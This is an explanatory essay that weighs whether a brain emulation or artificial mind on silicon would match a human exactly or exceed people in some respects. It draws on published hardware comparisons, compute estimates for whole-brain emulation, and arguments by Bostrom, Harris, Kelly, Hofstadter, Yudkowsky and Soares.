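# Could a silicon mind match a human brain exactly, or would it be superhuman in some respects?

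## The claim and what it means

The human brain is a network of somewhat fewer than 100 billion nerve cells, and a digital computer is a network of tiny electronic switches made mostly of silicon. Many philosophers and computer scientists think a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Some of them have also asked whether the resulting mind would be equal to a person's or better at some things because of its hardware.

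One answer, the argument from hardware, is that a silicon mind would be superhuman in some respects because of its parts. Transistors switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and computer memory returns exactly what it stored. On this view, a mind made of such parts would share some of these advantages, and somebody would have to hold it back deliberately to make it no better than a person at anything. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, made a short version of this argument in 2015 in Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*. He called "human level" intelligence a false goal for engineers and wrote that any artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar settings) would outdo people "unless we take extraordinary steps to hobble it". He allowed one exception, a machine that copies a human brain "with all its limitations". That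 exception is large, because copying a brain is the only plan that anybody would expect to produce an exact match.

### Neurons and chips

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside roughly 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. When it rises above a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and the cell produces a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long that travels down a thin fibre called the axon.

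The axon passes its signal on at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), put the number of synapses at about 5,000 per neuron. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes. The brain has no master clock that tells its neurons when to fire, and the same input to a neuron does not always produce the same spike.

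A digital chip, by contrast, is built from transistors that act as switches, each either on or off. Designers wire them into circuits that perform operations such as adding two numbers. A clock signal ticks billions of times a second, and at each tick the chip stores the results of the last step and starts the next. Between ticks the voltages settle to a clear 0 or 1, so small disturbances die out instead of building up. Apart from rare faults, the same program with the same input gives the same output every time.

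To run a neuron on a chip, programmers describe the neuron with numbers and have the chip update them over and over. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single number V stands for the voltage, and the chip computes

V_next = V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

Here I is the current arriving through the synapses, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, V_rest is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and Δt is a short time step, perhaps 0.1 milliseconds. If V_next passes the threshold, the program records a spike, resets V, and adjusts the input of every neuron downstream. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes models ranging from these simple units to much more elaborate equations that track the ion channels in the membrane, and from synapses of fixed strength to synapses that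 change with their history of spikes.

Δt in that equation is time in the modelled brain, and the rule doesn't fix how long the chip takes to compute each step. A fast computer might simulate a second of brain activity in a hundredth of a second, while a slow one might need an hour. If the inputs are sped up or slowed down to match the model, the simulated neurons fire the same spikes in the same order.

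### The three steps

The argument from hardware has three steps, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the others.

1. Digital parts beat neurons at some operations.
2. A mind running on those parts gains from this.
3. An exact match with a human being therefore needs deliberate limitation, a restriction that somebody adds so that the machine does no better than a person. Without it, the mind is superhuman in some respects.

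Few people dispute that digital components outperform biological ones at some operations. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the advantages of digital minds in a passage that the research group AI Impacts republished (*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*). The hardware advantages are the speed of computing elements and of the signals between them, how many elements can be combined, storage capacity, and reliability. The software advantages include being able to copy a digital mind, edit it, or load it with memories from another.

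It is harder to draw conclusions about the mind from its parts, as Bostrom's own remarks on memory show. Human working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about right now, has room for about four or five items. Bostrom granted that a direct comparison with a computer's working memory would mislead, but he thought it clear that digital minds could have larger working memories than people. That seems right about minds that designers could build, but a copied brain would not necessarily hold more items in mind because it ran on a machine with plenty of memory chips. Bostrom made a similar concession about swapping memories between machines, which needs a shared format. The first emulated brains, he wrote, would not be able to exchange high-level knowledge this way.

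Kaj Sotala, a researcher who surveyed the advantages of digital minds, counts as a hardware advantage only what a machine has beyond the minimum hardware needed to roughly match a human brain's processing power and memory. By this definition, a computer that can barely run a brain model in real time has no hardware advantage, even though its transistors are far faster than neurons, because modelling the brain uses up the extra speed. Whether a silicon mind would think faster than a human therefore depends on how much computation a brain model needs, as well as on how fast the transistors are.

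The third step depends on the word "deliberate". If an emulated person forgets telephone numbers because the copied circuits forget them, nobody has deliberately limited that mind. A computer too slow to run the model faster than a living brain is not a deliberate limitation either. But an engineer who fitted a faster computer with a timer, to keep the emulated person at an ordinary human pace, would be adding a deliberate limitation. Harris's phrase "with all its limitations" describes copied limits like forgetfulness better than added ones like the timer, which may be why he could treat brain emulation as an exception to his own rule.

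### Necessarily, or by default

People who make this argument differ in how much they claim. On the strong reading, a silicon mind as capable as people in every respect must exceed them in some respect unless somebody restrains it. On the weak reading, it will exceed them by default because of how people are likely to build such machines. One convincing example of an unrestrained silicon mind with no advantage over people would refute the strong reading, even if such a mind were possible only in principle. The weak reading would still hold if such minds were rare or people had little reason to build them.

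Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, argued in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that once computers reach human intelligence, "they will necessarily soar past it". His reason was mainly that machines can share knowledge easily, not that transistors are fast. A person who has learned French cannot load that knowledge into somebody else's head, whereas machines could pass on what they learn to billions of others at once. This advantage of digital storage is real, but it probably doesn't justify the word "necessarily". Each machine that receives the French speaks it only as well as the machine that learned it, so the gain is in how quickly a machine can pick up skills and how many it can collect. Somebody also has to do the copying, so a machine whose owner never connects it to another gains nothing from this advantage.

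The argument for the weak reading is better. AI Impacts (2014) considers a definition of "human-level AI" that requires a machine to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill. Under that definition, a machine doesn't qualify until its worst skill reaches human level. By the time a robot can wait on tables as well as a person, its chess program will have been beating champions for decades. AI Impacts concludes that the first human-level machine would probably be much better than people at many things, and might look "very super-human".

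That reasoning doesn't depend on hardware, though. Even if neurons switched as fast as transistors, engineers would still make progress on some skills before others, and the first machine to pass every test would still be better at some skills than others. Evidence that a capable machine beats people at several tasks therefore supports the conclusion of the argument from hardware more than it supports the claim that hardware is the cause.

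### Copying a brain and performing like a person

"Matching a human brain" can mean at least three things. Zanichelli and colleagues separate two of them, using definitions from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, however it works internally. An emulation produces the same outputs by reproducing the original's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

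Their example is a language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that there was none. The model is a simulation that works within the range of its data and will probably fail outside it.

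Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation at all from how good an emulation it is. For the first question, they propose a threshold called a "minimal brain emulation" and grade models on criteria such as the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, and whether connections can change. They require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the neurons. Faithfulness is then a matter of degree, measured by how closely the model's predictions fit the living brain. How close a fit would count as exact is a separate question.

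The remaining sense of "match" is human-level performance, which does not involve copying a particular brain. A machine performs at human level if it can do what people do about as well as they can. AI Impacts notes that people who use the phrase "human level" are usually thinking of economically valuable skills and do not require the machine to be indistinguishable from a person. Some mean a machine that can reproduce human work at any cost, while others mean one that costs no more than a human worker.

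Whether a match could also be superhuman depends on which of these senses is meant. A machine that performs at human level can be better than people at anything, as long as it isn't worse at anything that matters. The diary model might well recite every entry word for word, which the author could not do, and still be a good imitation on most days. An emulation must also reproduce the original person's limits. If she could not multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head and the emulation could, without having learned how, then the copy is inaccurate.

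Speed is the exception, because the same sequence of brain states can run fast or slowly. Bostrom made this point in a 2005 postscript, writing that an upload (an emulation of a particular person's brain) on a fast computer would at first be "functionally identical to the original organic brain" yet could run much faster. If he is right, one mind could match a human brain in everything it does and still be superhuman in speed. Harris differs from Bostrom here because he left emulations out of his prediction.

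### How little "superhuman in some respects" requires

A pocket calculator is superhuman in one respect. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* argues that exceeding human ability at something is therefore too weak a test for superintelligence, since calculators would pass it, as would dogs, which are better than people at catching drug smugglers. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gives the example of a squirrel, which can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns.

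Superintelligence is a much higher standard. Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do many things that no individual can. Bostrom does not consider them intellects, and they are much worse than a person at many tasks, such as conversing in real time.

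His fast upload falls between the calculator and this definition. Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. The name is a little awkward because such a mind may not meet the definition that opens his paper. A thoughtless person who thinks a thousand times faster is not obviously wiser than the best human minds. But speed alone could still matter a great deal. Harris imagined a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

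To show that an unrestrained silicon mind would be superhuman in some respects, the argument from hardware needs only one ability at which the mind beats people, and that ability need not be important. The conclusion is therefore less alarming than it may sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, argue in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage over humanity. That depends entirely on the dimensions, since calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for half a century with no such result.

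Yudkowsky and Soares are, with Bostrom, the argument's best-known defenders. They base their case on speed, but they acknowledge limits to the comparison between transistors and neurons. They describe a crude electronic brain in which each neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuits work out which ones fire next. They say this device would run at the speed of transistors, but it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and it could not learn. They still expect that a version with enough detail would think ten thousand times faster than a human, on what they regard as generous assumptions.

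Kelly accepts more of this than the title of his essay suggests. He calls the calculator "a genius in math" and expects machines to surpass people along many separate dimensions. But he denies that silicon could think in a very human way in real time, and he expects cost to limit attempts to copy human thought in another material. In his view, machines would be superhuman in some respects but would not exactly match a human brain in any.

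The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised a different doubt in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about the levels at which one can describe a mind. In answers reprinted in Unearned Wisdom's *Gödel, Escher, Bach and A.I*, he held that a program's emotions would be by-products of the whole system's organisation, and that nobody would write a "mistake-making" subroutine any more than a subroutine for falling in love. If he was right, a machine with a mind like ours would make mistakes like ours without anybody building them in.

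## Hardware figures for transistors, neurons and whole brains

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early comparison of neurons and electronic parts in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), an unfinished book published after his death. The electronic parts of his day were much faster than neurons, but far bigger, and they used far more energy. He concluded that a brain works by running a huge number of slow parts at once, while a computer does better with fewer, faster parts that work one after another.

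Neurons no longer have the advantage in size. The body of a typical neuron is 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, and a modern chip fits tens of thousands of transistors into that area. Electronics' lead in speed has also grown. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times, according to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of the hardware figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reprinted by AI Impacts (2022). Carlsmith also puts the speed of nerve signals at "some hundreds" of metres per second, which is high, since the fastest fibres in the human body reach about 120. Light travels at 300 million metres per second in empty space and at about two-thirds of that in a glass fibre.

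A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If each of its 86 billion neurons has 5,000 synapses and fires about once a second, some 430 trillion signals cross synapses every second, so the brain uses about 0.05 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per signal. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip that data centres use in 2026, draws up to 1,400 watts and can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.6 picojoules per operation.

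| Property | Neurons | Digital hardware | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing or switching rate | At most hundreds of spikes per second | About 2 billion clock ticks per second | Digital, by about 10 million times |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in glass fibre | Digital, by more than a million times |
| Precision | Low, and varies from spike to spike | 16 to 64 binary digits, repeatable | Digital |
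| Storage | Limited by the skull, recall inexact | Expandable, recall exact | Digital |
| Working life of a part | Often a human lifetime | Usually five to ten years | Neurons |
| Energy per operation | About 0.05 picojoules per signal at a synapse | About 0.6 picojoules per 16-bit operation | Neurons |
| Connections per unit | About 5,000 | Usually fewer than ten | Neurons |

The energy row understates the neurons' advantage, because a computer needs several operations to model one signal at one synapse, and it uses more energy fetching the numbers than calculating with them. A single transistor flip uses much less energy than a synaptic signal, but it also accomplishes much less. The row on working life needs qualifying too, because when a chip wears out, its owner can copy the contents to a new one, and nobody can do that with a neuron.

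The last row probably matters most for running a brain on chips. A neuron reaches thousands of others at once through its own branches, while a logic gate feeds only a handful of other gates. A chip therefore has to imitate those branches by storing a long list of addresses and sending messages over shared wires.

### A thousand steps per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the firing-rate row into a claim about how fast a mind could think. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second at most. They then suppose that the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor steps in a row. Even with only a billion switches a second, the sum comes out as

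10^9 ÷ 10^2 ÷ 10^3 = 10^4

and the machine thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

The thousand steps allow for a lot of biological detail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and a pulse meets 999 influences along its route, each of which changes its strength in a way that depends on the one before. This covers what a spike does after it starts. Scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors it takes to model whether a neuron fires, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would still be surprised if the shortest possible chain of steps were much longer than a thousand. That seems reasonable, and they may even be understating the transistor's speed, because a signal passes through ten or more layers of logic in each cycle of a chip's clock.

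They are estimating serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding up 1,024 numbers shows how depth differs from total work. One adding circuit needs 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 circuits, the machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The depth drops from 1,023 to 10, but the machine still performs 1,023 additions, and it needs 512 circuits and the wires between them.

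Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand is a count of rounds, so the 10,000-fold speed requires a machine in which every neuron has its own transistors and all of them work at once. By a rough count, at 300 transistors each, the firing states of 86 billion neurons need about 26 trillion transistors, the number in only 125 Blackwell chips. But a brain that can learn also needs 430 trillion synaptic strengths that can change. If the machine stores each one as an 8-bit number in the fastest kind of on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, it needs about 2 × 10^16 transistors, or roughly 100,000 chips, before counting the wiring.

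None of this refutes the calculation, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a point about what physics allows. The calculation makes a good case that nothing in the sequence of steps forces a silicon mind to think at human speed. But how fast a particular machine would run a particular brain also depends on total computation, memory and communication, and the gap between transistors and neurons is a much weaker guide to those.

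### How much computation a brain takes

Researchers usually measure total computation in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For a brain model,

FLOP/s = number of parts × updates per second × operations per update

The level of detail changes all three factors. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model with a single changing voltage. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the sodium and potassium channels in the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, which raises the total to around 10^17 FLOP/s. To let the voltage vary along the cell's branches, a modeller has to divide each neuron into compartments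 and solve the equations in each one.

These figures don't include synapses, which outnumber neurons by thousands to one. Updating 430 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, a common time step, requires about 4 × 10^18 updates a second.

At the smallest scale, molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces between individual atoms. On powerful hardware, they can simulate an ion channel for at most a few microseconds, but many of the events that matter in a channel take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

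The best-known estimates by level of detail come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They cover 15 orders of magnitude, from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought three levels in the middle most plausible:

- A network of spiking neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s.
- A model of the cells' detailed electrical behaviour takes 10^22.
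- A model that also tracks the chemicals of each cell's metabolism takes 10^25.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's earliest dates for supercomputers to reach the three levels as 2019, 2033 and 2044. Supercomputers passed the first level, 10^18 FLOP/s, in the first half of the 2020s, only a few years later than the roadmap's date. Nobody has settled which of the three levels is the right one, and a machine that only just reaches the first is 10,000 times too slow for the second.

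### Matching what a brain does

Carlsmith asked a different question in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He wanted to know how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, whether or not the machine worked like one. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms, in only as much detail as its performance requires.
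- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the cost of the artificial version.
- The limit method works out an upper bound from the brain's energy supply.
- The communication method, which he treated only briefly, reasons from how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, based mostly on the mechanistic method. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts he happened to interview may have favored low estimates.

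One way to reach a figure near 10^15 operations per second is to assume that 430 trillion signals cross synapses each second and that each takes ten operations to model, which gives about 4 × 10^15. This total is much lower than the 2008 figures mainly because it counts operations at a synapse only when a signal arrives, and leaves out any chemistry that ten operations can't capture. The main dispute is whether ten operations are enough.

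The engineer Eric Drexler used the functional method to reach a similar number. He compared narrow AI tasks with similar tasks that neurons perform and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". AI Impacts lists his estimate but has not reviewed the estimates it collected, and Carlsmith gave this method less weight than the first. It is hard to know what a patch of cortex is doing, or whether the rest of the brain resembles it.

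The limit method rests on Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation that matters to behaviour erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many such operations a second. That assumption is the weak point, and Carlsmith did not think the method airtight. But he thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the bound allows.

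Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model with metabolism, 10^25, is more than a thousand times higher than this bound. The two are compatible because molecules in a cell simply react, while a computer modelling them must calculate every reaction, including the many that make no difference to what the person thinks or does. A faithful copy of the brain can therefore require far more computation than matching its performance would. Most of the disagreement between the estimates comes from how much of that chemistry they include.

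The estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues fall between the two approaches. They cover a simple scenario, with integrate-and-fire neurons and basic synapses, and a moderately complex one, with five-compartment neurons and synapses whose strength changes over the short term. Even the second omits neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons), the brain's non-neuronal cells, and long-term changes in synapses. Without those long-term changes, a mind running on it could not form new memories and so would not match a person exactly.

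### A human brain at mouse prices

The same authors give costs per neuron for a mouse brain, which makes it possible to work out a rough bill for a human one. A mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on the complexity of the model. Multiplying by 86 billion gives

- 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and
- 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

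A Blackwell Ultra's advertised speed applies to the matrix multiplications that AI models use. On the more ordinary arithmetic of neuron equations, it reaches about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the calculation alone would need 320 to 4,300 chips. But each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Memory therefore determines the number of chips, and many of their arithmetic circuits would be unused. Machines of about this size exist, such as El Capitan, an American supercomputer that has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

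The real computing requirement is probably higher. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a volume of roughly 440 cubic millimetres, with 500 million synapses in each cubic millimetre. That is about 3,000 synapses per neuron. Updating each synapse 10,000 times a second would take more than 30 million updates per neuron every second, several times the total of 4 million operations allowed for each neuron, so the figures must leave out most of those updates.

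An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second, a synapse needs updating in only one time step out of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven programs to cut the computation by several orders of magnitude, although the advantage shrinks in dense networks that fire a lot, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way. If the program updates everything at every step, they estimate that simulating a human brain in the moderately complex scenario needs a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s.

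Human neurons may also need more memory than mouse neurons. If each has 5,000 synapses instead of 3,000, at the same number of bytes per synapse, a whole human brain would need 2 to 4 petabytes. El Capitan could still hold that, but with little room for whatever the mouse model left out.

At 1,400 watts each, the chips in the low-cost version would draw 6 to 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is 300,000 to 600,000 times as much power as a brain uses.

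Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits behave more like neurons and are designed to handle events, uses less power than conventional hardware. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts, so 75 such systems would match the human neuron count on about 200 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only 128 billion synapses, about 110 per neuron. Matching the brain's 430 trillion synapses would take more than 3,000 systems and nearly 9 megawatts. The brain's energy advantage comes largely from how little power its many connections use.

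### The speed limit from communication

Besides enough arithmetic and memory, a brain model running on thousands of chips needs communication between them. If the shortest delay between a spike in one neuron and its effect on another is d, no spike that occurs during a stretch of brain time shorter than d can affect another neuron before that stretch ends. Each chip can therefore simulate a period d of brain time without input from the others, and then all the chips exchange the spikes they have collected.

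If an exchange takes a time c and the calculation for each stretch takes a time w, then the model covers d seconds of brain activity in c + w seconds of computer time. Its speed relative to real time is

d ÷ (c + w)

and since w cannot be less than zero, the speed can never exceed d ÷ c. With a delay of 1 millisecond and a fast computer network that delivers a message in 1 microsecond, the ceiling is 1,000 times real time. If the model contains faster connections, such as the electrical junctions that join some neurons directly, the chips may have to exchange data at every 0.1-millisecond step, and the ceiling drops to 100.

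Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000-fold speed would require the chips to exchange messages every 100 nanoseconds. Light in a glass fibre travels about 20 metres in that time, so a machine of 100,000 chips would have to fit into a fairly small hall, and that leaves no time for the switches that route the messages. Engineers could loosen the limit by putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip. The slow links would then carry only long-distance signals, which often take several milliseconds in the brain anyway. A single enormous chip would loosen the limit further. The 1,000-fold ceiling therefore applies only to one kind of machine, but faster transistors won't raise it, so a designer would have to shorten the distances or the messages.

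Memory bandwidth can limit a simulation's speed more than arithmetic does. A Blackwell Ultra reads about 8 terabytes a second, so reading its full 288 gigabytes takes 36 milliseconds. If the model has to read all of that memory for every 0.1-millisecond step, it runs 360 times slower than the brain, however fast the chip can multiply. An event-driven program avoids most of this reading. Spreading the model over many more chips also reduces how much each one has to read, but it costs more.

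This kind of bottleneck has been getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those growth rates compound to factors of roughly 59,000, 110 and 29. Brain models depend heavily on memory and data exchange, the two that have improved more slowly. The human-scale models that researchers have run are far slower than a living brain.

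### Kelly's objection from cost

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly objects that universal computation, the principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. He argues that two very different machines will therefore not be equivalent in real time, and that human-like thinking requires "equivalent substrates", by which he means wet tissue like our own. He adds that the closer engineers come to real brain tissue, the more sensible it becomes to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

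Universality doesn't guarantee speed, as Kelly says, but it doesn't follow that silicon can't keep up with a brain. A modern phone runs 1980s arcade games at full speed on a completely different chip, because the new chip is fast enough to make up for the slowdown from translation. Whether silicon could do the same for a brain depends on how much computation a faithful copy needs. Kelly is right for the foreseeable future if it needs 10^25 FLOP/s, but existing hardware can already do the raw arithmetic if it needs 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

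His case is stronger on price. Zanichelli and colleagues put a typical leading supercomputer at about $600 million. Over five years of constant use, that is nearly $14,000 an hour, before electricity, to run perhaps one person in real time. Few people charge that much for an hour's work. Prices will fall, though, and the objection will weaken as they do.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, accepts that copying a literal brain, "including all of its noise and redundancy", is likely to be inefficient on other hardware. It also accepts that people may always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than a silicon computer. But it argues that nobody needs "bottom-level perfection". A machine could solve problems in its own way, and even if it had to think like a person, better hardware might make up for the inefficiency.

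This works well as an answer to people who dismiss the dangers of AI, which is the post's purpose. It is less useful for judging whether an exact match is possible, because leaving out the noise and redundancy to save money also makes the copy less exact. A more faithful copy uses up more of the transistors' speed, which complicates the argument from hardware. At a high enough level of detail, an emulation would run slower than the person it copies, even if nobody restrained it.

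### What the estimates can and cannot settle

The table below shows El Capitan's 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s divided by several of the estimates. The results don't account for memory and communication, so the real speeds would be lower.

| Estimate | FLOP/s needed | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 10^15 | About 1,700 |
| Mouse costs scaled to a human brain | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | About 5 to 67 |
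| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | About 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behaviour | 10^22 | About 1/6,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with metabolism | 10^25 | About 1/6,000,000 |

For a chosen level of detail, figures like these show whether a given machine has speed to spare. Sotala counts as a hardware advantage only what a machine has beyond the minimum needed to match a brain, so the same computer has an enormous advantage in the first row and none in the last two. Only experiments on real neurons and brains can show which details change what the brain does, and therefore which row is right.

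Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to perform human tasks with the right software, not how much would be needed to emulate a brain. He noted that this software may be very hard to create. The most efficient program for these tasks might need much less computation than a brain model and have little in common with a brain.

FLOP/s measure the arithmetic that a computer does, not the arithmetic that a person emulated on it can do. If El Capitan used all of its 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second to accurately emulate someone who struggles to multiply 17 by 24, she would still find the problem hard, though she would perhaps work through it five times faster.

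## Which strengths of the hardware would reach the mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. He pointed out that neurons already do work that amounts to elaborate calculation, but this doesn't help people add up a grocery bill, because they can't load the prices into their own neurons. A thinking program would be in the same position, since its thoughts would sit many levels above the circuits that do the adding. Hofstadter expected its idea of the number two to be a concept much like ours, linked to couples, dominoes, even numbers and the word "too", rather than the pattern of binary digits an adding circuit uses. He thought these associations would make the program slow at sums.

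An emulated person would not gain her chips' speed and accuracy at arithmetic. Suppose she adds 38 and 47 in her head. Her chips perform trillions of multiplications in that time, but each one calculates something like how much voltage leaks from a simulated membrane in the next tenth of a millisecond. The chips never add 38 to 47. Her thought of 38 is a pattern of activity across many simulated neurons, as it was across the neurons of her living brain, so she adds the way she did before and can still forget to carry the one.

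To make her sums exact, an engineer would have to find the activity that stands for each number in her particular brain, translate it into binary digits, send those to an adding circuit, and adjust her neurons so that the right answer occurs to her. Nobody can yet do the first or last step for any number she might think of. It would be much easier to put a calculator on her virtual desk. Hofstadter considered this too, and thought the machine would then perform like a person with a pocket calculator. She would still make mistakes, because she could press the wrong key or enter the wrong sum.

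Hofstadter's argument is about which abilities a mind would get automatically from its hardware. It doesn't rule out designing a thinking machine with fast arithmetic built in, and current AI systems often use a separate program for arithmetic. Hofstadter also wasn't a reliable forecaster. In the same list, he predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM built only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

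Deep Blue's chips generated and scored chess positions, so faster chips meant better chess. An emulation's chips update neurons, so faster chips mean faster neurons, and the emulated person gets better at chess only in that she needs less time for each move. Whether a strength of the hardware reaches the mind depends on what changes to the program that would require, and some strengths require none.

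### Advantages that come with any emulation

People can speed up, pause, copy and back up a program without understanding how it works. They could therefore do the same with any emulation, provided that the hardware is fast enough for the first and large enough for the rest. An owner who knew nothing about neurons could save an emulated person's state to a disk, leave it there for a year, and restart her in the middle of a sentence without her noticing a gap. The owner could also start her on two machines, or keep last week's file in case this week's became corrupted.

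An emulated person would get tired and need to sleep, because fatigue is a state of the brain and a model that matches how a person performs late in the evening has to reproduce it. Carlsmith's summary of hardware advantages, which AI Impacts reprints, includes freedom from tiredness along with freedom from wearing out over decades, but only the chips are free from tiredness. The emulated person's owner could get around her fatigue by saving her every morning after breakfast and restoring that version when she tires. The restored version would be fresh but would remember nothing of the day's work.

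Ageing is a more awkward case. Chips wear out, but the owner can move the program to new ones, so the hardware doesn't make the emulated person age. A living brain loses cells and connections, though, and the model has to reproduce this loss to match that brain for 40 years. If the model follows the chemistry of each cell closely enough, the decline will happen by itself. Otherwise, the programmers will have to add equations solely to impair her. That comes close to Harris's idea of hobbling, and freedom from ageing is probably the advantage of emulation that best supports his side.

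Even so, she might not stay at her best forever. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a possible economy of emulated people, argued that part of mental ageing comes from experience and would affect emulations too. As people adapt to the world they know, they find it harder to adapt to another. Hanson expected emulated workers to become less flexible after a long career and retire, often to a slower and cheaper speed, while employers made new copies from younger versions. An emulation running at 1,000 times real time would reach this point sooner, since it would get through a 40-year career in about 15 days.

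Running fast also creates a problem with the senses. If the emulated person lives in a virtual world that runs as fast as she does, she can't tell that anything has changed. But suppose she runs at 1,000 times real time and somebody outside speaks to her. A sentence that takes three seconds to say would last 50 minutes for her, and she wouldn't be able to hear it, because a voice at 200 vibrations a second would reach her simulated ears at one vibration every five seconds, far below the lowest note a person can hear. The engineers would have to record the sentence and play it to her a thousand times faster. So they could speed her up without understanding the brain, but she would need some extra equipment to use that speed among ordinary people.

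### Calculators, perfect records and larger changes

An emulated person would still forget things, even though the computer running her stores data exactly. The computer records the strength of each simulated synapse without error, but when new learning changes those strengths, an old memory fades, and the computer then stores the faded version just as exactly. For her to remember everything she reads, someone would have to build her a connection to a separate data store.

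Old backups offer a strange way around this. A version of her saved on the evening after a lecture still has the lecture fresh in mind, so her owner could start that version and let the two talk. But she would be consulting her earlier self as she would a colleague, and running both would take a second machine of the same size.

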